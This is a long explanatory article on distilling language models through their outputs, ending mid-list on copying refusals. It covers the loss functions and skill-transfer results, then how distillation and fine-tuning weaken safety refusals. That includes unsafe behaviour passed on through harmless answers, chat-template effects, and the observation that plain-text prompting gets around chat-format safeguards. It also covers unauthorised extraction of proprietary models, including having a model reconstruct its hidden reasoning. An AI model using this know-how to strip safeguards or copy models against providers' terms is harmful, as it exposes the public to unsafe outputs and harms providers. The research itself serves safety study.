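# Distilling frontier AI models through their outputs: what transfers besides skill

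## What does it mean to distil a model through its outputs?

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the behaviour of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to train a small network to imitate a large one that was accurate but slow, so that running the model needed less computing power. With large language models, a developer can also distil a rival company's model, with or without the rival's consent, by sending it questions and training on the replies. In output distillation, the student trains on text the teacher has produced, and the developer sees neither the teacher's weights (the numbers inside the network that are set by training) nor the full probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words).

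### How developers build and sell a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model learns to predict tokens in pretraining, which adjusts its weights over a vast body of text and also gives it language and general knowledge. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons through problems and declines requests it judges harmful, which researchers call refusal. Distillation usually comes after pretraining, so the student already has knowledge, and often habits, of its own before it trains on the teacher's text.

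Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and read every probability it computes. The strongest commercial models stay on their owners' servers, and customers reach them through an API, an interface that lets a program send a message and receive a reply. The provider decides what information to return. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, describes an option that returns the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of each token in the reply, along with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives. Not every model supports this option. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to remove it from their requests.

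Providers also hold back most of the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI bills customers for the trace's tokens without showing them, and Anthropic returns at most a summary. An outsider can count on getting only the text of the answer.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In the classic method, described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the student learns from the teacher's whole list of probabilities, called soft targets, instead of from the single correct label. The probabilities of the wrong answers are informative because the ratios between them reflect how the teacher generalises. For example, a network that recognises a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot".

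For a language model, take one context: a prompt plus the text written so far. Let q(a) be the teacher's probability for token a in that context and p(a) the student's. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σₐ q(a) log p(a) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the teacher's entropy, which measures how evenly the teacher spreads its probability. Since the student cannot change H(q), lowering the loss means lowering the other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σₐ q(a) log [q(a)/p(a)], which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

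Some teachers put nearly all the probability on one answer. For these, Hinton and colleagues divided the network's raw scores (logits) by a "temperature" T before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, which makes the smaller ones easier to learn from.

In their experiments on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the data used for the transfer. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single number, the student's built-in bias against answering "3". It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

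### Learning from sampled text

Now suppose the developer has only the text. The student trains on each answer as if it were ordinary training data, raising the log-probability of the tokens that appear in it. For an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, where cₜ is the prompt plus everything before position t, the loss is:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | cₜ)

The teacher's probabilities appear nowhere in this formula, but they decide which tokens turn up in the data. At any one context the teacher produces token a with probability q(a), so the average loss over many draws is

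Σₐ q(a) × [−log p(a)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

This loss is the same as the classic one, since it equals the cross-entropy exactly and the KL divergence up to a constant. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) gives the same identity for whole sentences, and Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. The identity holds for the distribution the text was actually sampled from, so if the provider's settings suppress unlikely tokens, the student learns a distribution with those tokens suppressed.

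A small example shows how the two methods differ. The prompt is "Tomorrow will be", and the three possible next tokens are "sunny", "cloudy" and "wet". The teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student currently assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives the direction and size of one training step on the student's logit for each token, before scaling by the learning rate.

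| Token | Teacher | Student | Step from full probabilities | Step if the text has "sunny" | Step if the text has "cloudy" | Step if the text has "wet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| cloudy | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| wet | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

With the full probabilities, every step correctly raises "sunny" and lowers the other two. With sampled text, the student gets one word and no information about the alternatives. Three times in ten that word is "cloudy" or "wet", and the step raises a word the student already gives too much probability. The sum of the last three columns, weighted by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, equals the fourth column. The losses for the three possible words, 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61, likewise have a weighted average of 0.89, which is the teacher's entropy of 0.80 plus a divergence of 0.09.

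A finite sample limits how precisely the student can learn the teacher's probabilities, especially for rare outputs. In ten draws there is a 35% chance that "wet" never appears, and a student fitted closely to those ten would learn that it is impossible. In real data, the context a few tokens into a long answer is usually unique, so the student gets only one draw from it and has to estimate the teacher's probabilities by generalising across similar contexts. Something the teacher does once in ten thousand answers may not be in the data at all. The developer also has no direct record of how the teacher answers prompts that nobody sent, though the missing 3s suggest that the student may still learn something about those answers.

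People still train students on a teacher's text alone, despite the loss of information. In machine translation, Kim and Rush trained the student on the one translation that a search procedure ranked highest, rather than on sampled translations. On average, this single output held 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German to English and 2.3% for Thai to English. These students still beat those trained on word-by-word probabilities in one of two language pairs and about equalled them in the other. *SODA* (2026) calls the same method, ordinary training on the teacher's text, the standard baseline when the teacher is a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude.

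### What a developer can collect

Besides answers to questions, an API will return several kinds of output that are useful for training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models, describes requests for most of these outputs.

- **Answers.** The student imitates the content and wording of a finished reply.
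- **Reasoning traces.** Open-weight reasoning models print theirs in full. Where the provider hides them, a developer can ask for a substitute: Anthropic reports prompts that had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. Nothing guarantees that such a reconstruction matches the hidden original.
- **Tool-use transcripts.** These record a model at work on a longer job, calling a search engine, running code and reacting to what comes back. They are the raw material for training agents.
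- **New tasks.** The teacher writes the problems, and the student practises on them.
- **Grades.** The teacher marks the student's answers against a rubric, a list of criteria, and the marks become the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The last two are easy to overlook because the student may never imitate a sentence the teacher wrote. If a program can check the solutions, teacher-written tasks influence the student only through the choice of problems. Grades pass on the teacher's judgement of what a good answer is, which may well include taste or caution that has little to do with skill.

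### On-policy distillation

Training on a teacher's text has a weakness that more text does not fully fix. The student practises only in contexts that the teacher's own writing leads to, but once deployed it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. If it takes a wrong step in a proof, the teacher's clean solution doesn't show how to continue from there. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace this concern to older work on imitation learning. That work showed that a small error rate ε per step can, in the worst case, build up to a total error of order εT² over T steps, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the total error.

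In on-policy distillation, the student rather than the teacher writes the text, and the teacher scores or corrects it. In Thinking Machines Lab's version, the student drafts an answer, the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token, and the student receives log q(a) − log p(a) as the reward for token a. In the weather example, a student that writes "sunny" receives a reward of log(0.7/0.5), or +0.34, and one that writes "wet" receives log(0.1/0.2), or −0.69. Averaged over the student's own drafts, this reward is the negative of KL(p ‖ q), the divergence with its two arguments swapped. This reversed form penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not, whereas the ordinary form penalises it for missing things the teacher might write.

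On-policy distillation is attractive because it can save computation. Thinking Machines Lab used it on a student model that had already trained on 400,000 teacher-answered prompts and scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The student's score rose to 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation.

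This method is hard to use when the teacher is available only through an API, because it needs the teacher's probability for tokens that *the student* chose. OpenAI's API, on the models that offer log-probabilities, gives them for the tokens of the model's own reply. The two models must also divide text into tokens in compatible ways. Thinking Machines Lab used open-weight Qwen models as both teacher and student, which avoided both problems.

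When a teacher returns only text, researchers can partly work around the lack of token-by-token probabilities. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator scored highly. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) bases the reward on rubrics drawn from the teacher's answers. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher reads the student's attempts and writes corrections. These methods provide a judgement on an answer or advice about it, but they don't recover the teacher's probabilities for each token.

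Plain imitation copied more of the teacher's phrasing but less of its answer quality when Ye and colleagues trained the same student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, both ways. The version that imitated GPT-5-Chat's text shared more short word sequences with the teacher, but the model that graded the answers gave it lower marks for quality.

### Who distils whom

Developers use the same loss functions in three different practices. A laboratory can distil its own model, with full access to the weights and probabilities and no need for permission. Anthropic says that frontier laboratories do this routinely to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A developer can also distil someone else's model where the licence or contract permits it, and some providers support this. OpenAI's interface, for example, has a setting that stores a model's replies for use in the company's own distillation product.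 The third practice, unauthorised distillation, is output distillation that breaks the provider's terms or access rules. US government documents call it "adversarial distillation". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* traces that term through the measures Washington took in April 2026.

What the student learns depends on its access to the teacher and the relation between the two models, but not on whether the distillation is permitted. Results from one setting may therefore not carry over to another. Most laboratory experiments use small open-weight models that researchers can inspect and alter internally. The public accusations concern large proprietary models, and outsiders can check neither the teacher nor the training data.

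None of the losses above has a term for skill. They train the student to match the teacher's distribution over text, so it can learn whatever properties of the teacher that text carries. The developer can steer this only by choosing prompts and filtering replies. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that a student can still learn unsafe behaviour from answers to harmless prompts. They weakened the refusals of a Qwen2.5 model by altering its internal activations, collected its answers to harmless prompts only, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. At the strongest setting, the copy gave unsafe answers to 60 of 100 harmful test prompts, compared with 6 for a copy trained on answers from the unaltered teacher. A person reading the training answers would have found nothing harmful in them.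 Teacher and student started as the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the effect may be weaker or absent between unrelated models.

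## How much skill does a student gain from a teacher's outputs?

Developers distil other companies' models mainly to make their own models more skilled. Experiments since 2023 show that the gain can be large on tasks the teacher's answers cover, and small or negative on others. The gain also depends on what the student learned in pretraining, and on whether the teacher's text includes reasoning or only finished answers.

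### Copying chatbots, 2023

Alpaca (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) was an early, inexpensive imitation of an OpenAI model. The researchers gave 175 human-written examples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and had it produce 52,000 more instructions with answers, which they used to train LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta. The data and training together cost less than $600. In a blind comparison on tasks such as writing emails, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. Alpaca also wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has been Dodoma since 1974.

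LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a LLaMA 13B model trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. GPT-4 scored each model's answers to 80 questions, giving each answer up to 10 points. Vicuna scored 638 in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code, and that Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning.

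Both comparisons measured how good the answers looked to a reader. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such students had become more capable. It trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15% after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Tests of coding and general knowledge showed no improvement either.

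The students had learned style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time and the student 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did on a second try. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, the student laid out its answer much like ChatGPT's, but the content was wrong throughout.

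In the same experiments, Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. Training on these raised the larger model's score on that benchmark from 20% to 27%, closing most of the gap to ChatGPT. So the students could learn from a teacher's answers when those answers resembled the test. Training on general conversations did not improve them across the board, and switching to a larger base model helped more than adding conversations.

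### Training on reasoning traces

A chatbot's reply to a mathematics problem may contain little more than the result. A reasoning trace also contains the attempts, checks and corrections that led to it, and the student trains on all of them. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Ten weeks later, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions reported training a student on its outputs.

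In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, first on solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten at greater length, then on tens of thousands of long solutions distilled from o1. OpenAI hid the original traces, so the team prompted o1-mini to expand the summaries it returned, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024). The student solved 13 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 12. The team reported that their student had surpassed o1-preview, but a lead of one problem means little, and the actual teacher, o1-mini, solved 21.

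Huang and colleagues also tested how training on mathematical traces affected other abilities. They trained a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on 10,750 examples made from about 5,000 o1 solutions and their Chinese translations. Its scores on two sets of open-ended questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. Its factual accuracy fell slightly on SimpleQA, from 10.6% to 10.4%, and more on a Chinese test, from 69.1% to 62.7%. The same pattern had appeared in 2023 in much weaker models.

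Far fewer examples were enough for a large gain in mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them, and picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those 1,000 traces took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The choice of examples mattered a lot, since training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%. Adding the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning raised the 50.0% score to 56.7%, but that extra gain came from longer reasoning at test time, not from the teacher.

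The team judged that only 53.6% of the chosen traces reached the correct answer. The student still improved, which suggests that it learned a way of working through problems more than particular solutions.

The largest published comparison of this period is in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from the company's own reasoning model, R1. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, against R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen base model of the same size without a teacher, using reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and that model scored 47.0%. The distilled student also scored higher than this model on science questions (62.1% to 55.0%) and programming (57.2% to 40.2%).

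The student benefited from the computation DeepSeek had already used to train R1, a far larger model, with reinforcement learning, so this result does not make imitation a better source of skill in general. Still, for a developer with a small model and access to a strong teacher, copying the teacher looks like a better choice than reinforcement learning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also reports that distillation did better, with only a small number of distilled examples.

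The table compares the students of this period on AIME 2024. For Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, two other open models, it uses the scores listed by Muennighoff and colleagues.

| Student | Teacher | Training examples | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | o1-mini | tens of thousands | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| s1 (32B), without added "Wait" | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
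| Sky-T1 (32B) | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| R1's Qwen student (32B) | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

No student matched its teacher. The students in the last two rows are the same size and had the same teacher, and the one trained on 47 times as many examples scored about nine points higher. The test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared training on 59,000 examples with training on 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points.

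### When the teacher is much stronger than the student

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) fits a formula for the student's loss that depends on four quantities:

L_S ≈ L_S(N_S, D_S, N_T, D_T)

Here L_S is the student's cross-entropy, N_S its parameter count and D_S the number of tokens it distils on. N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameter count and number of training tokens. In the underlying experiments, improving the teacher helped the student up to a point but eventually made the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had earlier proposed that each student size has one best teacher size, which developers could predict from small trials. Both works measure how well students model text in general, so their results do not convert directly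 into exam scores.

A similar problem appears with reasoning traces, though. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models of 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently gain from long traces or from larger teachers. They did better on a mixture of long and short solutions, or of solutions from larger and smaller teachers. Later work, which *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reviews, found that even a small amount of long-trace data can sharply degrade a small student.

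R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, came much closer to R1 on some tests than on others. It scored 83.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. It scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8%, and 16.9% on programming, compared with 65.9%. Its AIME score was still three times that of GPT-4o, a far more capable general model without reasoning training.

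One likely cause is that a correct solution can include steps that a weaker model cannot continue from. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes measuring this for a given student by revealing part of the teacher's trace, letting the student finish it, and counting how often the student reaches the right answer. A correct trace that the student can rarely complete may be poor training data for that student.

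The best teacher can also vary with the task. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students of 0.6 billion parameters to summarise and classify articles. On summaries, the student of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 75.1, and the student of a system built on a 120-billion-parameter model scored 71.0. On classification, the larger system's student scored 66.3, while the students of two 8-billion-parameter teachers scored 55.3 and 57.8.

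### Where students stand in 2026

The R1 students learned from a model released in January 2025. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports results for more recent commercial teachers, with Llama-3.2-3B trained on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student's score rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. Training on questions with only final answers raised it to just 3.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning. Training on summaries of the traces also helped, though less than training on full traces. This matters because some providers return no more than a summary.

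On MATH, which is harder, the same student's score rose from 1.0% to between 12% and 16%, though training on answers alone had raised it to 11.3%. Starting scores this close to zero are probably due partly to the model not having learned to present answers in the form the test requires. If so, the rise from 1% to 12% overstates how much mathematics it learned.

There is much less evidence about agentic skill, meaning the ability to plan, use tools and carry out long tasks. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of Chinese documents, describes one attempt from February 2026. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. This shows that developers are distilling planning,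 but not how much of GPT-4o's ability the smaller model acquired. A student trained only on its teacher's transcripts should do worst on long tasks, because errors compound.

According to the same review, distillation can preserve selected skills in a cheaper system but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. That fits the laboratory results, but it does not establish how much particular Chinese models depend on distillation. AsiaOne's sources disagree about this.

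### What limits the gain

A student's pretraining sets much of the limit on the skill it can gain. DeepSeek trained Qwen students of four sizes on the same 800,000 samples from R1. On AIME 2024, they scored 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. But a Llama student with 70 billion parameters, also trained on R1's samples, scored 70.0%, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. The difference is probably due to what the two base models had learned before.

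Benchmark scores can also make a student look more capable than it is. Teams that distil reasoning tend to train and test on mathematics. The pool of questions for s1, for example, included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021. Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the test, but the student had still practised on the same type of problem. A high score is then good evidence of skill at competition mathematics but weak evidence about anything else, as the o1 student's falling factual scores show.

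A third limit is that imitation gives a student no feedback on solutions the teacher never wrote. Reinforcement learning provides that feedback, because a program can reward any correct answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, without example traces, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use reinforcement learning on its distilled students, but expected that adding it would improve them substantially. *RLKD* (2025) supports that expectation. It took students already trained on a teacher's traces and rewarded them for matching the structure of the teacher's reasoning. The students improved further, most clearly when they had several attempts at each problem.

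In a small experiment, *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to improve Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which initially scored 62.6% on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.8%. Training the original model on its own correct answers raised it only to 63.4%, while training it on correct answers from the version improved by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.2%. So reinforcement learning produced answers of a quality the original model did not have, and imitation passed on nearly all of the gain. The transfer may have been unusually easy because the teacher and student were versions of the same model.

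### Does distillation add ability or bring it out?

Muennighoff and colleagues argue that their student already had the ability to reason from pretraining and that the 1,000 examples "just" activated it. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues similarly viewed fine-tuning as a light method for teaching a model to extract what it knows. The best argument for this position is that 1,000 traces seem far too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch. The opposing view is that a teacher's text contains methods and facts the student lacked.

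To test this, researchers give a model k attempts at each question and count the question as solved if any attempt is right, a measure called pass@k. If a model solves a question with probability p on one attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that gets a question right 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single try, but it has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 tries. If training only brings out existing ability, the base model should therefore catch up with the trained model when k, the number of tries, is large.

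Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Models trained with reinforcement learning failed it, beating their base models at k = 1 but falling below them at large k. R1's 7-billion-parameter student stayed above its base model. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can extend the range of problems a model can solve, whereas current reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The s1 team's check is less informative. They gave the Qwen model up to 64 attempts without fine-tuning and took the most common answer, which did not match the student's performance. But a majority vote discards a correct answer that appears only a few times, so it cannot show that the model lacked the ability.

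Kim and colleagues then asked which part of a teacher's answers helps the student. They trained a student only on questions that the base model could already answer given many attempts, so the teacher contributed reasoning patterns but little new knowledge. The student's first-try accuracy rose, but the range of questions it could solve did not grow meaningfully, and it did worse on the hardest ones. DeepSeek's student improved in both first-try accuracy and range, which Kim and colleagues attribute to new knowledge in R1's 800,000 samples. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two students also differed in the number and choice of examples.

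Tang and Yang (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. They invented 25 "facts", each a random table for combining pairs of digits, so a model could not work out an entry it had not learned. The student had learned 20 of the tables and could apply them one after another, but it almost always failed at branching calculations, which require keeping one result aside while working out another. One teacher had also learned the other five tables, and a second teacher could do branching calculations.

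On-policy distillation transferred the branching skill but few of the facts. Averaged over four models, students of the second teacher scored 79.1% on branching patterns that neither model had trained on, compared with 0.7% for a control. Students of the first teacher answered only 13.1% of questions about the new tables, and 15.7% with 32 attempts. The student had rarely succeeded at branching before, so it is hard to describe the branching result as bringing out an existing ability. But the skill consisted of arranging facts the student already knew, which is also how Tang and Yang describe it.

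The difference comes from the loss function. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which barely penalises a student for never writing the correct digit. When Tang and Yang switched to KL(q ‖ p), accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% in Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% in Gemma-2-2B. Ordinary training on a teacher's text also minimises KL(q ‖ p), so a developer who has only a rival's answers can teach a student new facts, as long as the answers contain them. The 2023 results from 6,000 targeted questions suggested the same.

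The same split appeared outside the invented tables. Qwen3-4B's score on competition problems rose from 17.4% to 23.9% after on-policy distillation from a teacher trained on mathematics. After distillation from a teacher that had information about recent news, its score on questions about 2026 fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, although that teacher scored 84.6%.

Switching to the other form of the loss does not always protect factual recall. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports that in mid-training, a stage between early pretraining and post-training, both forms improved reasoning but weakened factual recall compared with ordinary training on the same data. Before distillation, one student with 1 billion parameters matched its teacher on facts but was well behind it in reasoning, so reasoning was most of what it could learn from that teacher.

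## Do refusals carry over?

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that US companies build in against uses such as developing bioweapons or attacking computer networks. A White House memo adds that distillers can remove safeguards. Experiments partly support these claims. Distillation on ordinary tasks does not teach refusals, and it often weakens those the student model already had. But how much they weaken varies widely, and a developer who wants refusals can copy them or train them in afterwards.

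### Why distillation can leave refusals behind

Output distillation trains a student model to reproduce the teacher's answers to the prompts the developer collected. It therefore teaches refusal directly only if the teacher refused some of those prompts, and most distillers have little reason to collect refusals. The three campaigns Anthropic describes mainly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, where teachers seldom refuse. Developers also often delete the refusals they do receive, and a filter that keeps only correct solutions removes them automatically. A developer hiding from the provider also has reason to avoid harmful prompts, because sending thousands of them would probably attract attention.

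Providers also run separate software that screens requests and replies, and a student trained on the model's text does not acquire that software. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company's model has a safety score of 89.3 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with its external risk-control system and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on this test to questions about intellectual property, and advises anyone who deploys the model to add a similar control system.

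Whether a student refuses harmful requests depends on its training before distillation. A pretrained model with no refusal training may never learn to refuse. A post-trained model can already refuse, but may lose that behavior as it learns from the teacher. A developer can also copy refusals deliberately, by sending the teacher harmful requests and training the student on its replies. A low score on a safety test is not enough to tell whether a student lost its refusals or never had any.

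A student can lose refusals even when nothing in its training data is harmful. A likely reason is that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, according to earlier work cited in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Once a model has written "I can't help with" or "Here are the steps", it usually continues the same way. Training on thousands of helpful answers makes helpful openings more likely. This can extend to answers to harmful requests, because the same weights produce them.

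### What harmless training data do to refusals

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in three model families. Llama 8B taught Llama 3B, Gemma 9B taught Gemma 2B, and Qwen 7B taught Qwen 3B. The students, which could already refuse, trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. The training objective gave equal weight to matching those answers and matching the teacher's probabilities.

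The team varied the prompt template, the fixed formatting that software wraps around a message before the model reads it. One set of students trained on plain text and another with a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Both sets then took the safety tests in chat format. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model answered, on two of the four tests.

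| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Training with the chat template weakened refusals in every row, by 4 to 35 points. Training with plain text weakened them much less, except for Llama on HarmBench. The plain-text students also learned less, scoring about 24 or 25 for matching reference answers on ordinary instructions, compared with 29 or 30 for the chat-template students.

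Much of the damage to refusals comes from further training on helpful answers, whoever wrote them. In a control without a teacher, the students trained only on the reference answers, in chat format, and their SORRY-Bench rates ended within about two points of the distilled students' rates in all three families. On HarmBench, distillation did more damage than the control to Llama (39.8% against 22.5%) and Gemma (19.6% against 13.3%), but not to Qwen.

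Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's outputs. They tested this by giving teacher and student different templates in the Llama and Gemma pairs. When only the student used the chat template, HarmBench rates rose by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.2 for Gemma. When only the teacher used it, Llama's rate fell by 0.7 points and Gemma's rose by 0.9. The student's template does seem to matter slightly more, but differences of one or two points are weak evidence. Both students' rates rose more when the templates matched. They rose by 27.6 points for Llama and 8.0 for Gemma when teacher and student both used the chat template, and by 17.6 and 2.7 when both used plain text. Whether the templates match may therefore matter more than which model uses the chat template.

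The students had also changed internally, not only in the wording of their answers. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse depends heavily on one direction in its internal activations, which researchers can estimate by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. After plain-text training, this refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original, where 1 means identical. After chat-template training, the similarity was between 0.53 and 0.75. In Gemma, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction also fell by about half.

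Plain-text training protects refusals less well than the table suggests. When the team gave the safety tests in plain text, the students trained on plain text had weaker refusals too. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate rose from 19.9% to 41.0% and Llama's from 35.2% to 50.6%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose the format, so a safeguard that works mainly in chat format is easy to get around.

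These experiments used the teacher's probabilities, which an outsider copying a commercial model usually cannot see. They also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and used general instructions instead of reasoning traces. Unauthorised distillation probably has an effect in the same direction, since ordinary fine-tuning did too, but the size may differ.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

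The six models distilled from R1 are a more realistic case, because they trained on a large set of text from a reasoning model. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares them with their undistilled counterparts on Chinese-language safety tests. Average accuracy at identifying risky content was 76.2% for the undistilled models and 2.2 points lower for the distilled ones. Two measures of how well the models declined harmful requests also fell after distillation, one by 1.3 points from 60.7% and the other by 4.9 points from 55.6%.

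These losses are too small to fit the idea that distillation removes safeguards entirely. One reason may be that the students refused few requests before distillation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) lists the models DeepSeek started from, and only the largest, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was instruction-tuned. The averages could also hide a large loss in one student, and results in Chinese may not hold in English.

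### Copying refusals on purpose

Pathmanathan and Huang studied what happens when a developer does try to transfer refusals. They used a version of deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI that teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They gave a reasoning model a prompt together with the safety policy for that topic, such as self-harm or crime, and collected its reasoning and its answer. Some prompts were harmful and some harmless.
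2. A second model that classifies harmful text filtered the results.
3. They deleted the policy and trained the student on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so the student had to learn to apply rules it could not see.

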